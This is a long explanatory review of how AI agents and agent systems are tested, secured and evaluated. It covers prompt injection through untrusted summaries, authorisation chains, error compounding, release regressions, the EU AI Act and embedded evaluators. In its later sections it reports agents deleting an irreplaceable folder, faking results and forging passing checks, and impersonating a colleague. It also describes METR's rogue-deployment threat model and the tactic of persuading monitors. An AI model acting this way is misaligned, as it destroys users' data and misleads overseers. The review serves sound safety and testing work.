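A system can violate CaMeL's guarantee even when each of its agents satisfies it. Suppose a coordinating agent has one agent summarise ticket 812, then tells a payments agent to "process this request", followed by the summary. The summary contains the customer's words, which the payments agent's planning model treats as trusted because they are now part of an instruction. In assume-guarantee terms, the payments agent assumes that its instructions contain no untrusted text, but the coordinator doesn't guarantee this.

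Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if any tool returns untrusted data. They propose giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a value from a tool. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the two channels. On the maintenance benchmark, adding the second channel lowered task success by another 3.2 points.

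Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, consider chains of different controls, such as a gateway followed by an adapter that translates requests for the payment service. Suppose the gateway approves $18.50 to "the card used for order 812", and a faulty adapter turns this into somebody else's card number. The amount is still correct, and the adapter's digital signature is valid, because a signature proves only who wrote a message. Zheng and Yang prove that every protected action has a valid authorisation behind it if seven conditions hold:

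1. The task starts from an authority that the system has verified.
2. Each component's guarantees satisfy the next component's assumptions.
3. Every security-relevant value stays the same, or a trusted source confirms the change. For example, the shop's card records could confirm which card belongs to order 812.
4. No component can increase its own authority, and an untrusted value can fill a protected field only with a permit for that exact value and field.
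5. The approval and the final action match in every detail.
6. Immediately before acting, the last component checks that the approval is current and unused.
7. Every route to a protected action goes through such a check.

Permits can be narrower than the task's overall authority. In one example, a finance task may pay up to $10,000, but only up to $200 if the amount comes from an external document. The sixth condition also prevents a second payment when the payment tool times out and tries again. Both attempts carry the same reference number, so the second attempt returns the result of the first.

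Zheng and Yang tested a prototype on 2,560 simulated attacks, made from 32 kinds of fault in four settings. None caused a harmful action. All 700 legitimate tasks went through, and all 200 ambiguous ones went to a person. A simpler combination of a gateway and a permit for the final action failed in 65.6% of attacks, because nothing connected what the gateway had approved with what the adapter produced. The full set of checks took about seven milliseconds. But Zheng and Yang designed both the faults and the defences, and the test used no language model. The results are good evidence that the code enforces its own rules, but they don't show how often a real attack would succeed. The proof covers the abstract design, not the Python code.

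### Proof-carrying certificates

The assistant also sends explanations, and a limit on payments doesn't make those accurate. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes checking the calculations that turn a model's outputs into a decision. A certificate is a proof about one such calculation, and Lean checks the proof. It could prove that a refund equals the price minus the return fee, given the price and fee that a model extracted, but not that the kettle is cracked. If a proof depends on a model's judgment, the certificate lists that judgment as a named assumption, which an auditor can see and reject.

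One kind of certificate concerns whether an answer agrees with its sources. A model splits the answer into claims and judges whether the retrieved documents support each one, contradict it, do both or do neither. Ordinary code then adds up the weights of the contradicted claims, including any that the documents also support, and blocks the answer if the total is above a threshold. If the policy supports nine of an explanation's ten claims and contradicts the tenth, a score that counts only support is 90%. With equal weights, the contradicted claim carries 10% of the total, so a threshold of 5% blocks the explanation.

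Lean can prove that the code applies this rule correctly, but the model may still misjudge a claim. In a trial on questions from HotpotQA, the method caught every contradiction Koomullil had inserted but blocked 6.4% of good answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of good answers to catch all the contradictions.

Koomullil also combines certificates into a limit on how much an input can change without affecting any step's decision. Each step i has a margin mᵢ, the largest change it can tolerate, and a gain gᵢ, the most by which it can magnify a change. The limit for the pipeline is

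B = minᵢ (mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁))

Suppose three steps have margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the first two have gains of 2 and 1.5. The limits for the three steps are 0.3, 0.2/2 = 0.1 and 0.5/(2 × 1.5) ≈ 0.17, so the pipeline tolerates a change of 0.1, the smallest of the three. Lean has checked this result for two steps but not yet for longer pipelines.

A proof is useful only where its premises hold. One certificate requires that rewording a text changes its embedding (the list of numbers a retriever uses to compare texts) less than changing its meaning does. This was true of 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short, deliberately difficult queries. Customers' messages are often short, so the shop would have to measure how often this holds for them before relying on the certificate.

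### Judgments that code cannot make

A third kind of certificate requires an agent's action to meet written preconditions. In a trial on a test file system, it blocked 67% of unsafe actions, short of Koomullil's 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden commands. It blocked no legitimate actions. The unsafe actions it missed got through because the preconditions didn't cover them, and no proof about the code could have revealed that. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls making a policy match its intended objectives an open problem. Similarly, if a trusted component in CONTINUITY misreads an invoice, the later checks will enforce the mistake. The shop therefore has to test the policy as well as the code, for example by running October's refunds through it and having staff review what it allows and blocks.

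Some policies are hard to write because no code can define a deserved refund or a clear explanation. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that a click at the same coordinates could log in or delete data, depending on what is on the screen. They left out policies on individual actions but could still fix the plan in advance, and their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

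The shop may fill such gaps by putting a model inside the gateway, for instance to judge whether a photo shows a cracked kettle. That check has a failure rate, so the shop has to measure it like any other prompted call. The surrounding code is still useful because it can limit the model to answering yes or no, while taking the amount and the card from the order. If tests estimate that the model wrongly accepts 3% of claims, and the code enforces a limit of $100 per payment, the shop would expect to make 300 undeserved payments on 10,000 claims and lose at most $30,000.

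A lower cap would reduce the possible loss but give staff more work. Suppose 4% of legitimate refunds are above $100 and 25% are above $40. Lowering the cap from $100 to $40 would cut the largest possible wrong payment by 60%, but staff would have to handle 2,500 of every 10,000 legitimate refunds, up from 400. If the extra work led them to approve requests at a glance, the shop could be less safe than before.

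## Which failures appear only when the whole system runs?

Some failures depend on conditions that a test of one part usually leaves out, such as a long conversation, a record left by an earlier customer or a second agent working on the same order. For example, a test of the payment gateway can't show whether overworked staff approve refunds without reading them, because the test doesn't involve staff. Developers tend to discover these failures in end-to-end tests or after release, but once they understand one, they can often reproduce it in a much smaller test.

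### Five poor fits between classical testing and agents

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, surveyed research on whether agents can be trusted in use. Theirs is a mapping study, which sorts and counts papers without judging their quality. From 4,767 records they kept 262 papers. They argue that agents fit badly with five assumptions of component testing, which the refund assistant can illustrate:

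| Mismatch | What component testing assumes | The refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | The same complaint can lead to different tool calls |
| Decomposition | Results for the parts, plus some integration tests, support claims about the whole | Many failures come from the way steps, records and customers interact |
| Specification | Requirements are explicit properties of inputs and outputs | "Pass difficult cases to staff" depends on context |
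| Environment | Test doubles can represent working conditions | Customers, policies and outside services keep changing |
| Temporal | Software that was correct at release stays correct | Stored records and updates change its behaviour |

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that the middle column simplifies classical testing. Weyuker's axioms had already established that testing the parts doesn't necessarily test the whole, and engineers of cars and aircraft have long dealt with changing environments. Mirto and colleagues see three difficulties as new or much worse with agents. Nobody can list an agent's possible actions in advance. Tool descriptions written in ordinary language serve as contracts, and they can change without notice. An agent's memory makes its behaviour depend on its history.

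They still recommend these component methods, each for a limited purpose:

- component tests for parts with stable inputs and outputs, such as the $100 rule;
- contract tests where the assistant meets an outside service;
- hazard analysis, in which engineers work out in advance how a particular tool call or handoff could go wrong;
- fault injection, in which testers deliberately return bad tool replies or corrupt the messages between agents;
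- change control for model versions and tool descriptions.

Of the 262 papers, 105 are mainly about how well agents carry out tasks, which is the largest group, and only 14 are mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. One reviewer chose all the papers, so the selection may be biased. But a second reviewer sorted them independently and put only 10 in the group about time, so the sorting doesn't explain the shortage. Mirto and colleagues constructed the defects in the study's three cases, which come from medicine, industry and transport. The cases illustrate the mismatches but don't show how often such failures happen.

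### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing a task without error falls to one half after

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A team could then test single steps and calculate how long a task the agent can manage.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and then show that models can do much worse than it predicts. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

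To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy on that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The conversation was equally long in each case, so the errors caused the drop. These models answered without reasoning first. Versions of Qwen3 that did reason first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

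Reasoning does not always protect so completely. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. On 60 hard questions from four mathematics competitions, seeing the wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by about 33 percentage points on average. GPT-5 lost about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 2. Telling the open models outright that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks.

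The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the adding task, the reasoning models did not look back at their earlier answers, but a model that sees a failed solution to the same problem may be inclined to reuse it. An assistant that has misread the refund policy and then has to answer a customer's objection is closer to the second case.

For realistic tasks, the best figures come from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 agent runs, most of them on software repairs or on tasks in a computer's terminal, where people had labelled each step right or wrong. These are the chances that the next step is wrong:

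| Task | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The table alone does not prove that one error causes the next, because errors would cluster in the harder tasks even if they didn't cause each other. The rewritten conversations are better evidence that they do.

Whatever the cause, a test that starts each step from a clean history measures only the middle column. If a is the error rate after a correct step, b is the rate after a wrong one, and nothing earlier matters, the share of wrong steps in a long run approaches

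a / (a + 1 − b)

For computer use, that is 11.2%, more than double the 5.3% that a clean test would give. For software engineering, it is 4.8%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last, though the later steps may have been harder.

A team can include histories that contain mistakes among the inputs to its component tests, but it still needs full runs to learn how common those histories are and what the mistakes look like.

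An early mistake doesn't always ruin a run. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents that had made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents, which got less useful feedback, recovered only 19% of the time. The refund assistant may be more like the computer-use agents, since no error message appears when it misreads a policy.

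### Changes after release

An assistant that passed every test in October can fail in December even if its own code hasn't changed. Mirto and colleagues describe three possible causes: stored memory or retrieved documents change, a tool's behaviour or description changes, or the work itself changes. In the shop, for example, a refund record could make an honest customer look like a repeat claimant, a payment service could start to require amounts in cents, or customers could return many unwanted gifts after Christmas.

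Little research measures how often this happens. In the mapping study, only 40 of the 262 papers dealt with systems that keep memory between sessions, and 209 dealt with systems that don't adapt. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and likewise found many controlled evaluations but less evidence from sustained use.

Mirto and colleagues propose that developers decide in advance which changes invalidate a test result and which tests to repeat when those changes occur. The shop could, for example, rerun its pipeline tests whenever the payment service publishes a new version. This works only for changes that somebody notices, so the shop would also need to monitor the results of real requests.

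An agent can also run for so long that an update replaces its software halfway through, a combination that tests of either version alone would not cover. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic handled this with Claude Research, a product in which one agent assigns searches to several others. Anthropic kept both versions running and moved users across gradually. The product had also been missing information that was easy to find, and the team could not tell whether the queries, the choice of sources or the tools were at fault until it began recording production runs in detail.

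### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the problem to three changes in the product around the model. The model's weights and the API had not changed. gu-log (2026), a blog that quotes Anthropic's report, gives the dates:

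| Change | In effect |
|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 |
| Older reasoning cleared when a user returned to an idle session | March 26 to April 10 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to write less | April 16 to April 20 |

The second change contained a bug. According to the report, as quoted by Willison (2026), Claude Code was meant to clear the older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of the bug, it cleared reasoning on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself.

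Anthropic says that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and that early complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. This was partly because two of the changes overlapped for 12 days, none was in effect from April 10 to April 16, and each affected different users.

Tests that call the model through the API could not have caught any of the three changes, because such tests bypass the product. An end-to-end test would also have missed the bug if it ran each task without a break, since the bug appeared only after an hour's break. The prompt instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of that instruction alone might have passed.

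The loss of quality may also have been too small for a modest test suite to detect. ice-ice-bear (2026), another blog, links the prompt instruction to a 3% drop on an evaluation. A tester needs about 3,400 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 72%. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

The hard part of testing for the idle-session bug was knowing that an idle hour mattered. Once developers know this, they can easily guard against the bug with a component test that doesn't need a real model. The test could replace the clock with a test double, move it forward an hour, and then send two messages. It would check that the reasoning from the first message is still there when the model receives the second.

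### Several agents on one task

Suppose the shop adds a second agent to handle replacements. A customer with a cracked kettle asks for "a refund or a new one". The refund agent returns the $18.50, and the replacement agent sends a kettle. Each has followed its own policy and would pass its own tests, but together they have compensated the customer twice.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked at 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the failures began with a mistake by one agent, such as a bad decision or an invented fact. Only 11 began with coordination, which includes messages, delegation and handoffs, so clashes between agents that had each behaved acceptably seem to have been a minor cause.

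The other agents then usually failed to correct the mistake. In 72% of the 95 runs, a message or tool result contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those (about 60 runs) no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. A developer who relies on agents to check each other therefore has to test both whether a warning appears and whether it changes what the agents do.

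Claude did the labelling, following written rules. The study also contains no successful runs, so it can't show whether agents give the evidence more attention when a run succeeds.

The study also used a simple text search, which does not depend on Claude's judgment. It found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, one of the systems studied, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these cases, the people who first labelled the runs had blamed a different agent. This failure requires both a content filter and a harness that continues after the filter stops an agent.

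Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agents' own state to just before the mistake would have been enough to repair the damage in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the agents would often have followed the same faulty plan again.

Agents can also change things outside themselves. In one simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. A restart would not have restored the account's original name.

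### Customers and staff

Research on agents seldom includes the people who will use them. Of the 262 papers in the mapping study, 190 involved no person, and only 41 clearly had someone taking part or supervising. A high score for an assistant tested alone is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do with real customers.

Suppose the refund assistant handles 98% of requests correctly when the customer gives the order number and describes the damage, but only 60% when the customer leaves something out. The shop tests it with a language model that plays the customer and leaves something out 5% of the time. Real customers do so 30% of the time. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is Hamlet's, with the customer as the component that supplies the input:

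- Simulated customers: 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%
- Real customers: 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 60% = 86.6%

The assistant is the same in both cases. The shop could improve the second figure by having the assistant ask for missing details, but it has to test this on real people, because some will ignore the question or answer a different one. Customers can also misunderstand a correct reply. If the assistant says the money will go "to the original card", a customer whose card has expired may think the money is lost and claim again.

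According to Mirto and colleagues, an agent can pass staff too few cases as well as too many. Testing with a simulated reviewer who is always careful would not reveal that staff were overloaded. To find out, the shop could slip some drafts it knows are wrong into the staff's normal workload and measure how many they catch on quiet days and on busy ones.

### What end-to-end tests miss

End-to-end tests can expose many of these failures, but they are hard to build. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that such a test needs something close to the deployed system, realistic requests, and a way to check effects on files, databases and outside services. Grading and randomness are also most problematic when the whole system runs, and there is no accepted measure of when a team has tested enough.

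Rare failures are the most expensive to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant makes an improper payment on at most 0.1% of messages, the shop needs 2,995 runs without one. In Asgari and colleagues' study of test selection, coding agents cost about 45 cents per task. At that rate, the runs would cost about $1,350 per release. Testing a refund should cost less than testing a software repair, but checking each result adds to the cost. With only 300 runs and a true rate of 0.1%, the shop would have a 26% chance of seeing a failure.

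About two-thirds of the papers in the mapping study used simulated environments, but tests with simulated tools miss some failures. If the shop's simulated payment service always answers promptly, a test will never reveal that the assistant pays twice after a timeout. The shop can use fault injection to make the simulated service time out on purpose, but this only covers faults that someone has thought of.

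A test that grades only the result can also pass a run that did harm along the way. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and finished its task. The benchmark counted the run as a success. Across all the runs, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. The count is approximate because the judgments of the two language models used to assess the actions matched less often on this question than on others. Some agents also faked results or forged a passing check.

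A failed run can also look successful at the end. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step seemed correct by itself, so a grader that read only the assistant's closing message could easily miss the failure.

Reviewing whole trajectories automatically is still unreliable. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a run. The best results were 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. A much smaller model they trained for this task did better. Ordinary code can check for particular forbidden actions, such as opening another customer's record, but a keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions in their data.

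### Cutting the cost

Asgari and colleagues, whose method of sampling tasks by category could help the shop with repeat tests, tried 14 ways of choosing tasks on ten benchmarks. These are typical results for 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Error in the estimated success rate | Failures found | Cost of the runs | Cost per failure found |
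|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 | $1.64 |
| By category | 1.8 points | 29.0 | $47 | $1.62 |
| Hardest first, as rated by a language model | 25.8 points | 53.0 | $80 | $1.51 |

Testing on the hardest tasks finds almost twice as many failures per task, but barely more per dollar, because agents spend longer on hard tasks. The difficulty ratings add a one-time cost of about $8, which a team can spread over many agents. This approach is most useful when time is short or the number of tests is limited.

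Sampling by category was the most accurate method on five of the ten benchmarks, but it can be less accurate than random sampling. The benchmark closest to the refund assistant has 50 customer-service tasks for an airline. There, a sample of ten tasks gave a typical error of 13.0 points when chosen by category and 10.8 points when chosen at random. On programming-competition problems, the errors were 13.8 points by category and 4.2 points at random. A shop with a small test suite may do better to run all of it.

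Repeated runs add to the cost of testing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents in a computer's command line, about a third of agent-task pairs had both successes and failures across repeated runs. Results from a single run of each selected task can therefore change when the test is repeated.

Selecting tasks from the full suite also can't reveal a failure that none of the suite's tasks would trigger, such as one that occurs only after an hour's pause. The shop could look for such failures by giving each new version to a small share of its customers first and comparing their refunds and complaints with everyone else's. Some of those customers would experience the failures, so the $100 cap should be in place before the trial begins.

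## Do regulators and safety evaluators test models or systems?

They test both. The European Union regulates language models and the applications built on them separately, so two sets of rules apply to the refund assistant. The organisations that assess advanced models for catastrophic risks also work at both levels, because they make claims both about what a model could do regardless of who uses it and about whether a particular company's safeguards would stop it.

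### The EU's two sets of duties

The first draft of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models. Legislators added them after generative AI spread rapidly, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13 2024*. The scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now lists providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose models separately.

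artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into a variety of systems. The Act's preamble treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The refund assistant is therefore a system, and the shop is its provider if the shop builds it and runs it under the shop's own name. The company that trained the model is the model's provider, and the shop doesn't take over that role by writing prompts or connecting tools. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, even a firm that retrains a model normally becomes its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

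Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the developers who build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

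The shop's duties depend on how it uses the model. The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, so the shop's main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. If the shop used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk. The shop would have to manage the system's risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to its purpose. A good benchmark score for the model wouldn't meet the testing requirement.

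The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the dates. These are the main ones, based on *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator:

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
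| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws that the Act lists | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The model duties are therefore in force, but the strictest requirements for testing whole systems are at least a year away. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and the bodies that check compliance weren't ready. Without standards, a developer knows it has to test against suitable thresholds, but not which ones an assessor will accept.

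Sometimes one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Act has a special rule for this case, and the amendments give the EU's AI Office more of the enforcement, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The Office can now request information, run evaluations, require remedies and impose fines. This makes it harder for a company to deflect a regulator's questions by shifting blame between the model and the product.

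### What the model's provider tells the shop

The Act requires model providers to give developers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The required minimum includes the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, the formats and maximum length of its inputs, and the technical means of connecting it to other software. Providers that adopt the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, also agree to answer reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

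This is much less than the data sheet Hamlet and colleagues had in mind. The minimum list doesn't include failure rates for particular kinds of input, so the shop would still have to find out for itself how often the model misreads conflicting policy passages. In fairness, the provider can't test every policy a shop might write.

The car industry has a more demanding arrangement. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part not designed for a particular car. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car and shows the part is safe if those assumptions hold. The carmaker must then confirm the assumptions. Suppose a sensor supplier assumes the car will stop relying on the sensor within 50 milliseconds of an error signal. If a car takes 200 milliseconds, the carmaker can't use the supplier's safety evidence as it stands.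 The carmaker must change the car, have the part changed, or show that the difference does no harm.

This is an assume-guarantee contract in which somebody is responsible for checking the assumption. Nobody had that responsibility on the Ariane 5 project, where nobody had declared the inertial unit's operating limits. A model provider could do the same by stating, for example, which languages it tested and the context length beyond which accuracy falls. The shop would still need some tests of its own, because confirming that its documents resemble the provider's test documents is harder than confirming a delay in milliseconds.

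### Three sources of test inputs

NIST's ARIA programme, which assesses the risks and effects of AI, separates model testing, red teaming and field testing. In the pilot, even the model tests ran on complete applications. The three kinds of test differ mainly in who supplies the inputs.

For the refund assistant, the preset prompts could be 500 saved complaints. Red teamers would try to obtain refunds they don't deserve, and field testers would use the assistant as ordinary customers do. If red teamers succeed in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean 30% of customers will receive improper refunds. If none of 300 field testers receives an improper refund, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate among similar customers is at most 1%, but it has learned little about whether a determined fraudster could get one.

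Adversarial testing can also apply to either a model or an application, depending on the rules. The AI Act requires it for the most powerful models, while ARIA's red teamers attack an application. A company that reads "passed adversarial testing" in a provider's documents should check which one was tested.

### Dangerous abilities and working safeguards

Suppose a developer says that its model can't give meaningful help to somebody making a biological weapon. Anyone who obtains the model can choose the prompts, tools and harness, so the claim has to hold for all of them. If s(h) is the model's success rate on a dangerous task in harness h, and t is the highest acceptable rate, the claim is

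max s(h) < t

over every harness that a misuser could plausibly build. If a model succeeds 4%, 9% and 31% of the time in three harnesses and t is 20%, the claim is false. The average, 14.7%, is below the threshold but irrelevant, because a misuser would pick the third harness. If all three results were below 20%, the claim might still be false, since a better harness could exist.

Evaluators therefore give the model strong tools and careful prompting, and sometimes extra training. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to draw out a model's abilities as skillfully as likely misusers would, and to test it with tools that match those it will have in expected use. The tests must therefore run in a harness, even under a law about models.

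A claim about how well safeguards work applies to one deployment. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, independently each time. Someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 5%, unless the person can easily open new accounts. Testing the filter alone can't show which figure applies. The result also doesn't apply to another company that uses the same model without the filter.

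METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* separates the two kinds of claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

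Reassurance based on models' limited abilities stops being valid as models improve, and METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months. A later METR review raised the same concern about Anthropic's models as of July 2026, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

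In that review, METR criticized one use of a component test as evidence about a system. Anthropic had used a benchmark of models' ability to conceal their actions as a proxy for whether they could evade its internal monitoring. METR objected that the benchmark left out some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and that such tactics had since appeared in real incidents. It recommended attacking the monitoring system from end to end.

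The choice of claim matters even when everyone agrees about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. Such a threshold is supposed to come well before the danger, so a model can cross it while the overall risk is still low.

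### What outside assessors can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

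Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement in October. Six METR staff now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 reports. They can watch training and see the safeguards operate. They cannot see some material, including customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the model's architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in agreed categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR can still tell the public how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators get less information and narrower publication rights.

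Redactions can leave readers with little to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say what kind of evidence was missing. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, but no longer has to rely on Anthropic's alone.

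OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. The table combines details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the first phase |
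|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | To publish what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The alignment assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |
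| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the pilot doesn't meet the promise. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and give its unredacted findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

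How to fund evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is directly paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

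These assessors examine a company, including its training runs, its monitoring and its own tests. That is a larger unit than any in the refund assistant's table. Examining a company can reveal a problem that no test of a finished model would, but it provides almost no evidence about a shop that builds on the model.

### Military rules for fixed systems

Armed forces have long experience of approving complicated systems before use. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and offer options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether established methods could test such systems rigorously. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO,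 and identified eight assumptions about the thing under test, all of which agents weaken.

Many military rules call for a new test when someone declares a change to the system. In the study's hypothetical example, an agent tracks nearby ships and passes its record from one watch to the next. The agent stores its own inferences along with its observations, and both affect what it does later. After a month it may behave quite differently, but its version number is the same, so nothing triggers a new test. Freezing its memory would keep the earlier test results valid, but would also remove the feature that makes the agent useful.

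Another assumption is that testers know in advance what a system will connect to. In a second imagined case, several allied countries link their agents through a shared coordinator. When another country joins, the approved list of connections and the agreement about which country is responsible for which decisions are both out of date, even if each agent has passed its own country's tests.

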